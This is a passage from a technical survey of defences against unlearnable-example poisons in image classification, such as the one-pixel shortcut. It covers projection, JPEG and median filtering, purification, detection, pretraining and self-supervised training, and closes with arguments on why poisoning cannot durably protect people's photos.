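Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace the random choice with a learned one. They first train a ResNet-18 on poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut. A second program then searches up to 18 operations for the combinations that most increase this network's loss, with penalties for changing the image too much. They then use these combinations to train a new network.

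They tested six whole-image poisons but not the one-pixel shortcut. UEraser's fixed set of distortions did better than the learned combinations on all six, by 4 points for error-minimising noise and by 67 for autoregressive noise. This is partly because they learned the combinations on error-minimising noise and reused them for the other poisons. When they learned new combinations for one of those other poisons, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%.

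### Subtracting the pixel

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed orthogonal projection, a defence against class-wise poisons, in 2023. It finds the poison's signal with a linear classifier and subtracts it from every image before training the image classifier.

1. Treat each CIFAR-10 image as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, and train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 epochs. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one column per class.
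2. Find an orthonormal basis for these columns, which means ten directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the same space. The QR decomposition does this by writing $W=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are the basis.
3. Subtract from each image its component along the ten directions:

$$x_r = x-QQ^{\top}x$$

4. Train the network on the resulting images in the ordinary way.

The ten numbers in $Q^{\top}x$ measure how much of each direction the image contains, and multiplying them by $Q$ gives the part to subtract. Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, $Q^{\top}x_r$ is zero. The linear classifier's weights therefore no longer distinguish one image from another.

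Suppose the poisoner has made one pixel pure blue, (0, 0, 1), in every frog picture, and the classifier has found the direction (−1, −1, 1)/√3 at that pixel. The subtraction turns the frog's pixel into (0.33, 0.33, 0.67). It turns a grey pixel of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) in a truck picture into (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), so the two colours become quite similar. The pixel still has the same colour in every frog picture, so a trace of the shortcut remains, but the shortcut is much harder to learn.

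Accuracy on the one-pixel data rose from 15.35% to 87.94%, close to the 90.16% that the same procedure gave on clean data. Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 and got 88.98% with a ResNet-18 and 86.48% with a VGG-19.

A class-wise poison is easy to find this way because the same mark appears in all 5,000 images of a class, so it dominates the linear classifier's weights. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues displayed these weights as pictures, the poisoned pixel stood out. Projection also brought accuracy to 89.98% for class-wise error-minimising noise, but to only 65.17% for sample-wise noise.

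Projection fails when the linear classifier doesn't find the poison. Accuracy after projection was only 14.74% with adversarial examples as the poison and 13.03% with autoregressive noise. However, Zhu and colleagues report 84.69% for projection against autoregressive noise, and Wang and colleagues report 29.45%. The groups may have generated the noise differently.

A simpler method subtracts the average image of each class from every image in that class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this on the one-pixel data and got 12.62%. The poisoned pixel has the same colour throughout the class, so the subtraction sets it to zero in every frog picture. A classifier can identify the class from a constant zero as easily as from a constant blue. Subtracting a different picture from each class also adds a new class-wise mark.

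On clean CIFAR-10 data, projection lowers accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%, a smaller drop than adversarial training causes. The drop is much larger with more classes. On clean CIFAR-100 data, projection lowers accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%, while adversarial training lowers it to 59.23%. Projection removes one direction per class, so on CIFAR-100 it removes 100 of the 3,072 dimensions instead of ten, and these are the directions that best distinguish the classes.

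On CIFAR-100, projection reached 51.23% accuracy on images with class-wise random noise, which was higher than on clean images. This is probably because the classifier used its 100 directions for the noise, so subtracting those directions removed less of the objects. Projection should damage large photographs less because they have many more dimensions.

### Filters and compression

A trainer can also process the images with standard tools. Liu and colleagues tested several of these tools on twelve poisons. The table shows clean accuracy, in per cent, from their tests on three of the poisons and from Qin and colleagues' tests on the one-pixel shortcut.

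| Processing | Clean images | One-pixel shortcut | One-pixel shortcut (Qin and colleagues) | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68 | 36.55 | 14.69 | 21.05 | 8.17 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.17 | 19.29 | 13.38 | 12.41 | 9.26 |
| Median filter | 85.94 | 85.16 | not tested | 21.70 | 32.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 88.65 | 53.76 | 37.32 | 36.46 | 45.99 |
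| Greyscale | 92.41 | 42.44 | 19.88 | 93.01 | 9.11 |
| JPEG | 85.38 | 82.53 | 78.48 | 81.50 | 83.87 |
| Greyscale and JPEG | 83.79 | 79.10 | not tested | 83.06 | 81.94 |

The undefended one-pixel result of 36.55% is unusually high, possibly because Liu and colleagues trained for only 60 epochs, with a smaller initial learning rate than Qin and colleagues.

A median filter replaces each value with the middle value in a small window around it. Suppose a marked pixel has a value of 255 and its eight neighbours have values from 96 to 105. The median is about 101, so the mark disappears. The average would be about 118, and the pixel would raise the average in all nine windows that contain it, producing a wider, fainter spot. This may be why Gaussian blur, a weighted average, did not help.

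With the median filter, the one-pixel data gave almost the same accuracy as clean data, 85.16% against 85.94%. The filter removed almost all of the shortcut, and the remaining loss of accuracy came from the filter itself, which also removes fine detail from the object. Error-minimising noise survived the filter because it varies smoothly over larger areas.

JPEG compression instead removes the pixel by rounding. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A pixel that is 127 levels brighter than a plain background adds at most about 32 to the strength of any pattern. Liu and colleagues used a quality setting of 10, at which the steps for brightness are at least 50, so rounding removes nearly all of these contributions.

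Greyscale conversion works best against error-minimising noise, which differs strongly between the colour channels. It does little to the one-pixel shortcut because a blue pixel turns very dark and a yellow pixel turns very light, so both usually still stand out.

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by how long the poisoner trained the surrogate model. Networks tend to learn smooth, large-scale patterns before fine ones. A surrogate trained only briefly therefore produces smooth noise with strong colour differences, which converting images to greyscale removes, while a fully trained one produces fine-grained noise, which JPEG compression removes. When they made noise with surrogates from different epochs, later epochs gave finer noise. They treat the one-pixel shortcut, which needs no surrogate, as an extreme case of a fine pattern.

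A trainer who doesn't know which poison was used can combine greyscale conversion with JPEG compression. This gave at least 79% accuracy for eleven of the twelve poisons and 69.86% for the other. Training with this kind of processing took one-seventh as long as adversarial training. Compressing only the training images works best. When Liu and colleagues compressed the test images too, accuracy for the one-pixel data fell from 82.53% to 76.87%.

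JPEG compression at quality 10 is severe, and the accuracy it loses can outweigh the protection it gives against the poison. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it lowered accuracy from 77.44% to 57.79%. On CIFAR-100 with the one-pixel poison, Cutout did slightly better than JPEG, with 57.98% accuracy compared to 54.92%, and it barely affects accuracy on clean data. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tried milder compression on CIFAR-10. At quality 30, accuracy was 88.17% on clean data and between 81.50% and 88.41% for seven whole-image poisons.

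### Rebuilding the images

Generative models can remove marks by producing a new version of each image. A diffusion model learns from other images how to remove random noise. The trainer then adds noise to a poisoned image, which hides the faint marks, and uses the model to remove the noise.

Diffusion methods are less effective against a single strong pixel. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, AVATAR reached 66.16% accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut, compared with 75.62% to 88.60% on the whole-image poisons. Wang and colleagues got 61.47% on the one-pixel shortcut with ECLIPSE. Noise strong enough to hide a change of 8/255 probably doesn't fully hide one 16 times as large.

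A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, gives better results. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* limits how much information the code can hold, so the rebuilt image keeps the main content and loses much of the perturbation. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy for this method of 88.95% on one-pixel data and 93.29% on clean data. This may not be a new measurement, because several figures in the paper's comparisons exactly match those in older papers.

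BridgePure, a method from 2024, trains a diffusion model to turn poisoned images back into clean ones. It requires pairs of images from before and after poisoning, which a trainer can get if the poisoner offers protection as a public service, by submitting some clean pictures to it. The one-pixel shortcut wouldn't require a model, because comparing a single frog picture before and after poisoning would show which pixel to repair in all the frog pictures.

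Purification worked very well against whole-image poisons in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Across the eight poisons they tested, accuracy was 80.84% to 83.10% with JPEG compression and 85.13% to 88.72% with AVATAR, compared with 82.71% and 89.15% when the same defences were applied to clean data. The eight included their own poison, which resists adversarial training better than the other seven.

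### Detecting the poison

How quickly a simple model learns a dataset can also reveal that it is poisoned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained linear classifiers on complete CIFAR-10 images, and the table gives the classifiers' training accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Training accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 53.94 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 100.00 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.00 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 77.21 |
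| Adversarial examples | 62.40 |
| Autoregressive noise | 53.97 |

No linear model should be able to classify ordinary photographs perfectly, so 100% accuracy is a clear warning of a shortcut. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* turns this into a test that flags a dataset if a linear model or a two-layer network fits it suspiciously well. A linear model alone would miss autoregressive noise, because it fits images with that noise no better than clean ones.

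The same paper's defence combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise from a simple network. Cai and colleagues report that it reaches 78.83% accuracy on one-pixel data and 92.76% on clean data.

A trainer who suspects the one-pixel shortcut can remove it without a network. In each class, one of the 1,024 pixel positions has exactly the same colour in every image, so a short program can find that position and replace the pixel with the average of its neighbours. Saving the images in a lossy format makes the search a little harder because the colour then varies slightly.

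### More pixels

A poisoner can respond to these defences by marking more than one pixel. Wu and colleagues tested up to four, with these clean accuracies in per cent:

| Training | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 33.13 | 9.99 | 9.94 | 10.02 |
| Cutout | 61.68 | 39.99 | 25.42 | 20.15 |
| RandAugment | 71.18 | 46.45 | 34.66 | 33.51 |

A second pixel makes Cutout much less effective because the square has to cover both pixels to hide the class, which is impossible if they are at least 16 rows or columns apart. A fourth pixel adds little under RandAugment, and Wu and colleagues note that extra pixels make the marks easier to see.

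Marking more pixels may not help the shortcut survive the other defences. A linear classifier can learn several marked pixels per class as easily as one, and orthogonal projection would remove them together. A 3-by-3 median filter removes a mark that fills fewer than five of the nine positions in its window, so scattered pixels wouldn't survive. Wu and colleagues did not test either defence on shortcuts with several pixels.

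### Combining the pixel with noise

Wu and colleagues also combined the one-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise in a dataset called CIFAR-10-S. The noise survives Cutout and the pixel survives adversarial training, so neither defence alone removes both. A ResNet-18 trained on this dataset reached 10.61% accuracy with adversarial training, 24.38% with Cutout and 39.62% with RandAugment. The highest accuracy, 46.23%, came from combining adversarial training with RandAugment.

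Orthogonal projection raised accuracy only to 39.43% for a ResNet-18 and 51.94% for a vision transformer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the noise in this dataset as class-wise in their text but sample-wise in their tables. The tables are more plausible, because projection removed class-wise noise almost completely when they tested that noise alone.

CIFAR-10-S could be vulnerable to JPEG compression, which recovers more than 80% accuracy from either of its parts separately. Liu and colleagues didn't test this dataset, but when they averaged error-minimising noise with adversarial examples, JPEG compression still brought accuracy to 84.62%.

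### Poisons designed to survive processing

A poisoner who expects a particular defence can include it when computing the noise. Liu and colleagues did this for error-minimising noise by applying greyscale conversion or JPEG compression to the images during optimisation. When the trainer used greyscale, accuracy was 16.60% with noise made using greyscale conversion, compared with 93.01% for ordinary noise. The same approach failed for JPEG, where accuracy was 83.11%. Including both weakened the poison so much that accuracy was 48.93% even without a defence.

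Two poisons from 2026 survive much better. Wang and colleagues' dual-branch poison, which adds a colour shift to faint noise, kept ResNet-18's accuracy below 60% under each of seven defences, with 28.88% under JPEG compression and 57.49% under ECLIPSE. A colour shift changes whole areas evenly, so compression preserves it. A trainer who knows about the shift can normalise each image's colour channels before applying JPEG, which raised accuracy to 67.97%.

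Cai and colleagues kept their noise within 8/255. They trained a network to generate it and randomly deleted a band of frequencies from the images at each step, so that both coarse and fine patterns had to carry the signal. Accuracy was 12.23% after purification with the variational autoencoder and 10.50% after projection. Severe JPEG compression combined with a filter that removes fine detail raised accuracy to 54.56%, and milder compression raised it less.

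They also report 10.80% accuracy under adversarial training, compared with 84.99% for clean data and 70.56% for Zhu and colleagues' poison at equal budgets. The noise would be the first of this size to reduce an adversarially trained network to chance. But the comparison includes only one result for adversarial training, and the effect of such noise can depend heavily on the training budget. Tests at several budgets would show how far the result extends.

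### What to try when the poison is unknown

Since no single defence works against every poison, the trainer needs some clean, labelled test images to compare them. With 100 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. This is enough to tell a failed defence from a successful one, but not to choose between two good ones. On data like CIFAR-10, a sensible order would be:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the training images. This takes little computation, and a score near 100% suggests a poison that projection may remove. Projection costs about 4 points of accuracy if the data are clean, but it is a poor choice for small images with many classes.
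2. Train with RandAugment and Cutout. This adds little computation and doesn't lower accuracy on clean data, but it leaves most of the damage from error-minimising noise.
3. Compress the training images with JPEG, with and without greyscale. The processing is cheap, but at quality 10 it costs 9 to 11 points on clean data.
4. Purify the images with a generative model. The clean-data cost is about 1 point for the variational autoencoder and 5 for AVATAR, but the trainer has to build or obtain the model. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes this dependence on complex models and extra data as an obstacle to large-scale use.
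5. Use adversarial training if the other methods fail. It costs 7 to 11 points and several times the computation, and the trainer should also test the augmentations without it, because it can make a small, strong mark more harmful.

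## What can still be learned from poisoned images?

A trainer can learn from poisoned images without removing the shortcut. A network that scores 15% on clean images may still contain features of the objects that it doesn't use in its final answer. A trainer can also start from a network that already recognises objects, train without labels, or use the images for a task that the shortcut doesn't help with.

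### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-18 weighs 512 features to pick a class. Low accuracy on clean images could mean that the features contain little information about the object, or that the last layer gives most of its weight to the shortcut. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the following test to distinguish between these explanations.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on a poisoned dataset for 60 epochs and save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each one.
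2. Remove the last layer from each checkpoint and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new linear last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images.
4. Measure accuracy on clean test images and report the best checkpoint.

For comparison, a last layer fitted to an untrained network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing, because even random filters preserve some information about the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

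| Features from a network trained on | Best accuracy | Gain over random features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97 | |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09 | −1.88 |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 38.98 | 3.01 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 3.59 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70 | 11.73 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 22.76 |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99 | 34.02 |

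Ordinary training on clean data gives about 94% accuracy, 58 points more than the random features. The one-pixel network recovered a fifth of that gain, the network trained on adversarial examples recovered more than half, and the network trained on the combined poison recovered almost none.

Adversarial examples are a special case because their noise is made of features that a trained network associates with real classes. A network trained on them probably learns useful features but connects them to the wrong labels. With its original last layer, the network scored 7.96%, worse than guessing, but a new last layer can correct the connections. Autoregressive noise contains no such features. A network trained on images with this noise learns something about the objects in the first few epochs, but later training overwrites it.

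Picking the best of 60 checkpoints by test accuracy inflates these results. For most of the poisons, the best checkpoint came early, so a trainer who kept only the final network would get lower accuracy. The trainer could recover part of the difference by setting aside some of the 5,000 clean images to choose a checkpoint. The baseline is also uncertain, since a figure caption in the same paper gives the accuracy of random features as about 40%. Against that baseline, the combined poison brings no improvement and the one-pixel shortcut improves accuracy by 8 points.

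Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that every poisoned network gave a lower test loss than random features, which they take as further evidence of useful learning. This evidence is weak because a lower loss could come from less overconfidence alone. The loss with random features was 2.379, higher than the 2.303 that comes from giving every class the same probability, so the new last layer was overconfident.

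The result also depends on the architecture. With one-pixel data, a vision transformer reached 56.04%, 19 points above its own random baseline, but VGG-16 and GoogLeNet gained only 4 points.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images reached 82.6% accuracy, more than any of these retrained networks, so retraining is not a good way to exploit poisoned data. The test matters more for privacy, because a model with low accuracy may still hold information that the data's owner wanted to keep out of it.

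### Starting from a pretrained network

Many trainers fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on their own images. Two papers from 2026 both found in tests that this greatly weakens poisons.

*When Priors Backfire* starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet, replaces the last layer and trains all the layers. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* also starts from ImageNet weights but freezes the early layers. The table shows ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for three poisons that appear in both papers.

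| Poison | From scratch (*When Priors Backfire*) | Pretrained, all layers trained | From scratch (*Channel-Level*) | Pretrained, early layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 18.47 | 65.19 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 | 17.25 | 50.42 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25 | 23.17 | 13.62 | 55.29 |

A network's higher accuracy may not all come from the poisoned images. In *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuning on all 50,000 clean images gave 84.10% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 5,000 of them gave 67.57%. Fine-tuning on the full dataset with error-minimising noise gave lower accuracy than the 5,000 clean images did. With robust noise, the full dataset gave about the same accuracy as 10,000 clean images.

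The two papers' results agree for error-minimising noise but not for game-theoretic or robust noise. The frozen layers probably explain the difference for game-theoretic noise. In *When Priors Backfire*, freezing only the first block of layers sharply raised accuracy on this noise, which suggests that the noise works by changing the early layers. Freezing can't explain why robust noise did more damage in the paper that froze layers. The training settings also differed, and *When Priors Backfire* used a low learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values.

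Which layers the trainer freezes can matter more than whether the trainer freezes any. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports that a network trained on images with autoregressive noise reached 79.27% accuracy with the first two of its four blocks frozen, and 12.41% with the last two frozen. A network detects this noise with small filters that match the noise's pattern, and frozen early layers probably lack these filters and can't learn them.

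*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* offers a more general explanation. Let $\Phi$ be the output of the frozen layers. For small noise $\delta$,

$$\Phi(x+\delta)\approx\Phi(x)+\nabla_x\Phi(x)\cdot\delta$$

The noise reaches the later layers only if it points in directions to which the earlier layers are sensitive. Layers pretrained on photographs respond mainly to smooth, large-scale patterns, and most of the noise is finer than that. In the first two blocks, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so the later layers received almost the same input with or without the noise.

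The pretraining data also matters, and its size isn't the only factor. In *When Priors Backfire*, a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise scored 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after house numbers. The house-number dataset is at least as large as CIFAR-100, but digits are less useful for recognising animals and vehicles. In the other paper, CIFAR-100 pretraining did slightly better than ImageNet pretraining against two of the three poisons in the table.

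### Does pretraining defeat the one-pixel shortcut?

Neither paper tested the one-pixel shortcut, and older evidence suggests that pretraining helps much less against it. Wu and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, and it still learned the shortcut, though they report no accuracy. Malhotra and Bowers' ImageNet-pretrained networks also relied on a random pixel.

The strength of the mark is a likely reason. Early layers may barely respond to noise of 8/255, but ordinary edge and spot detectors should respond to a pixel that differs from its neighbours by half the full range, so freezing them wouldn't hide it. The learning rate could also contribute, because Wu and colleagues normally trained at 0.1, a hundred times the rate in *When Priors Backfire*, though they don't say whether they kept 0.1 for fine-tuning. Testing the pixel with a low learning rate and different frozen layers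 would help settle the question.

### Poisons made for pretrained networks

Both 2026 papers also present a poison that works better on pretrained networks. BAIT, the one in *When Priors Backfire*, uses the shuffling test as a training objective. The poisoner first updates a pretrained surrogate on poisoned images with their correct labels, then adds the frog noise to a truck image, for example, and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the image as a frog. Noise that can override the truck's features should also override the frog features the network learned in pretraining.

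The procedure uses progressively harder wrong classes, starting with those the surrogate most easily confuses with the true class, then random ones, and finally the least similar. Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with all three.

The poison in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* pushes the statistics of the surrogate's early features on poisoned images toward those of a reference network's features on clean images, so that frozen layers let the noise through. It held accuracy to 32.96% with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers.

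The trainer can respond by choosing different pretrained weights. When the poisoner optimised ordinary noise for one set of ImageNet weights, accuracy was 28% on a network with those weights and at least 45% on networks pretrained in other ways.

### Training without labels

Class-wise marks work because they predict the label, so a trainer might avoid them by not using labels at first. In contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning, the trainer makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image. The network learns to give the two versions similar features and to give other images different ones. For features $z$ and $z^+$ from the same image and $z_k$ from the others, a common loss is

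$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z^+/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose a batch has 512 candidate matches, about 51 of them frogs. The frog pixel can narrow the choice to those 51 but can't identify the right frog. It lowers the loss from $\log 512$, or 6.2, to about $\log 51$, or 3.9, and the network needs the picture to go further. With labels, the pixel alone could bring the loss almost to zero.

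Styborski, Lyu and colleagues tested self-supervised training, followed by a linear classifier, on seven poisons in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (2024). On CIFAR-10 with the one-pixel shortcut, a ResNet-18 reached 87.79%, compared with 27.24% for ordinary training and 90.55% for self-supervised training on clean images. That is one of the best results against this shortcut, with little accuracy lost beyond what self-supervised training loses even on clean images.

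They also developed VESPR, which trains one network on the contrastive loss and the usual label loss together. At each step, an adversary changes one version of the image by up to 4/255 to raise the label loss. Because the classifier tends to rely on the poison, this change should mostly hide it, so the network has to match the two versions using other features. The table gives clean accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, in per cent. CUDA is the poison that applies a different filter to each class.

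| Training method | Clean images | One-pixel shortcut | CUDA | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 77.66 | 51.00 | 6.10 | 14.18 |
| Ordinary, with contrastive learning's augmentations | 75.48 | 63.68 | 17.30 | 49.08 |
| Self-supervised | 70.96 | 62.22 | 26.12 | 65.30 |
| Both losses, no adversary | 79.66 | 70.14 | 21.82 | 70.02 |
| VESPR | 74.84 | 63.26 | 45.20 | 70.36 |

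On these larger photographs, the augmentations account for the whole gain from self-supervised learning against the one-pixel shortcut. Using them with labels worked slightly better than dropping the labels. The adversary lowered accuracy by 7 points, as expected if changes of 4/255 can't hide the pixel, though it also lowered accuracy on clean data by 5 points. It helped mainly against CUDA, where it more than doubled accuracy.

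Across all seven poisons, VESPR's lowest ImageNet accuracy was 45.20%, compared with 14.80% for self-supervised learning alone. The 14.80% came from a poison designed to disrupt contrastive learning, so a poisoner who expects training without labels can design a poison against it.

### Using the images for another task

A pixel that reveals the class gives no information about how far away each part of a scene is. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, therefore tested poisons on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. They trained one network, built around a shared ResNet, to classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions.

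The one-pixel shortcut, error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise had little effect, changing performance by about as much as random noise did. This is more surprising for scene classification than for depth estimation, because the classifier could still have used the mark. Perhaps the other tasks forced the shared layers to learn the picture's content, and the classifier then used those features. Ye and colleagues attribute the poisons' failure mainly to conflicts between tasks, which pull the same weights in different directions.

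They also propose measuring how much a network learns without using test accuracy. For the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer, they look for the small change $v$ that alters the training loss $L$ the most:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|$$

They call weights learnable if this value exceeds a threshold taken from clean training, and they divide the average number of learnable weights in the poisoned network by the number in a clean one. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.157 for the one-pixel shortcut and 1.639 for adversarial examples, the same order as in the last-layer test. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, the one-pixel ratio was 1.430 even though clean accuracy was only 3.30%. The ratio evidently measures how active training is, which may be high even when the network is learning nothing useful.

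Noise made for classification can also harm performance on another task. *When Priors Backfire* reports a test of BAIT on segmentation, which labels every pixel of a photograph with an object. The score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 84.4% to 60.4% for birds, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. Neither the owner of the images nor someone training on them can therefore be sure whether the poison will protect them in a task it wasn't made for.

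### From the owner's computer to the trainer's

In laboratory tests, the trainer usually gets exactly the images that the poisoner made. But a website may shrink, crop and recompress a photograph posted online before the trainer gets it, and the trainer may then resize it again.

Recompression alone can undo much of the protection from whole-image noise. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by an average of 38% for four poisons after JPEG compression at quality 75, which is ordinary for a website. At quality 50, *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reports that accuracy rose from 10.10% to 87.82% for error-minimising noise and from 29.00% to 77.65% for the robust version. In *When Priors Backfire*, even compression at quality 90, which is hard to notice, raised a pretrained network's accuracy on game-theoretic noise from 23.17% to 60.94%.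 BAIT was much more durable, with accuracy at 15.91%.

Similar measurements for the one-pixel shortcut are hard to find. Wu and colleagues tested added noise but not resizing or mild recompression, and other groups used much heavier JPEG compression as a defence.

- **Resizing** is probably the greatest threat. Halving an image's width and height by averaging turns each block of four pixels into one, so a difference of 127 levels shrinks to about 32. Reducing a photograph from 3,000 pixels high to 224 averages about 180 pixels into one, and the difference shrinks to less than one level. The owner would need to mark a block of roughly 13 by 13 pixels to leave one full-strength pixel.
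- **Cropping** can remove the pixel or move it. If the photographs have different shapes, a website that crops them to squares moves the pixel by different amounts, and the shortcut depends mainly on a fixed position.
- **Recompression** at quality 75 should leave part of the mark, because the rounding steps are much smaller than at the settings used as a defence. JPEG files often store colour at half resolution, however, which would weaken a mark that differs from its surroundings mainly in colour.

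Results on ImageNet also suggest that image preprocessing affects how well the pixel works. When Wu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues cropped the centre of each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, the pixel reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.68% and 3.30% respectively. Styborski and colleagues measured 51.00% with ordinary training. A common procedure for ImageNet crops a random region and resizes it, which would often remove or blur the pixel and may explain the difference.

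The one-pixel shortcut is therefore better suited to someone who distributes a finished dataset, with fixed-size images in a lossless format, than to someone who posts holiday photos.

### Why an owner cannot renew the protection

Even a mark that arrives intact has to withstand every method the trainer may use later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that this makes poisoning hopeless for protecting faces. The owner has to choose the change before posting a picture and can't alter copies that others have made. A trainer who has a copy can keep trying new methods on it.

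They describe this as a game with many rounds. In each round, users post newly altered pictures and the trainer adds them to a collection. Once a method can defeat the older alterations, the trainer applies it to the older pictures and can ignore the newer ones. A system trained on pictures of a person at 20 can still recognise them at 30, because faces change slowly. Better poisons therefore don't help anyone whose earlier pictures are already in the collection.

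Two tools for altering photographs show how quickly this can happen. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. It failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a system built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month. In these cases, the trainer only has to switch to a newer model and doesn't need to know anything about the tool.

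A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use the poisoning tool itself. Because Fawkes and LowKey are public, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of other people and trained a network to give the original and altered versions similar features. The network then recognised users of the tools even though it had never seen their original pictures. The researchers suggest that secret randomness for each user might block this approach, though it wouldn't stop a trainer who waits. Such randomness would help the one-pixel shortcut even less, because comparing the images of a class reveals the pixel.

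In these experiments, the trainer uses an existing network to turn faces into features and finds the closest match, whereas most tests of availability poisons involve training a classifier from scratch. The argument about timing doesn't depend on the model, but its force depends on how long the data stay valuable. A year's delay might help the owner of a commercial dataset but do very little for someone hiding their face.

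Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that a protection tool can leave people worse off. Someone who would otherwise have kept their photographs private may post them because they trust the tool, and when it fails, they can't take back the copies others have saved. The paper concludes that users' only hope is legislation restricting facial recognition.
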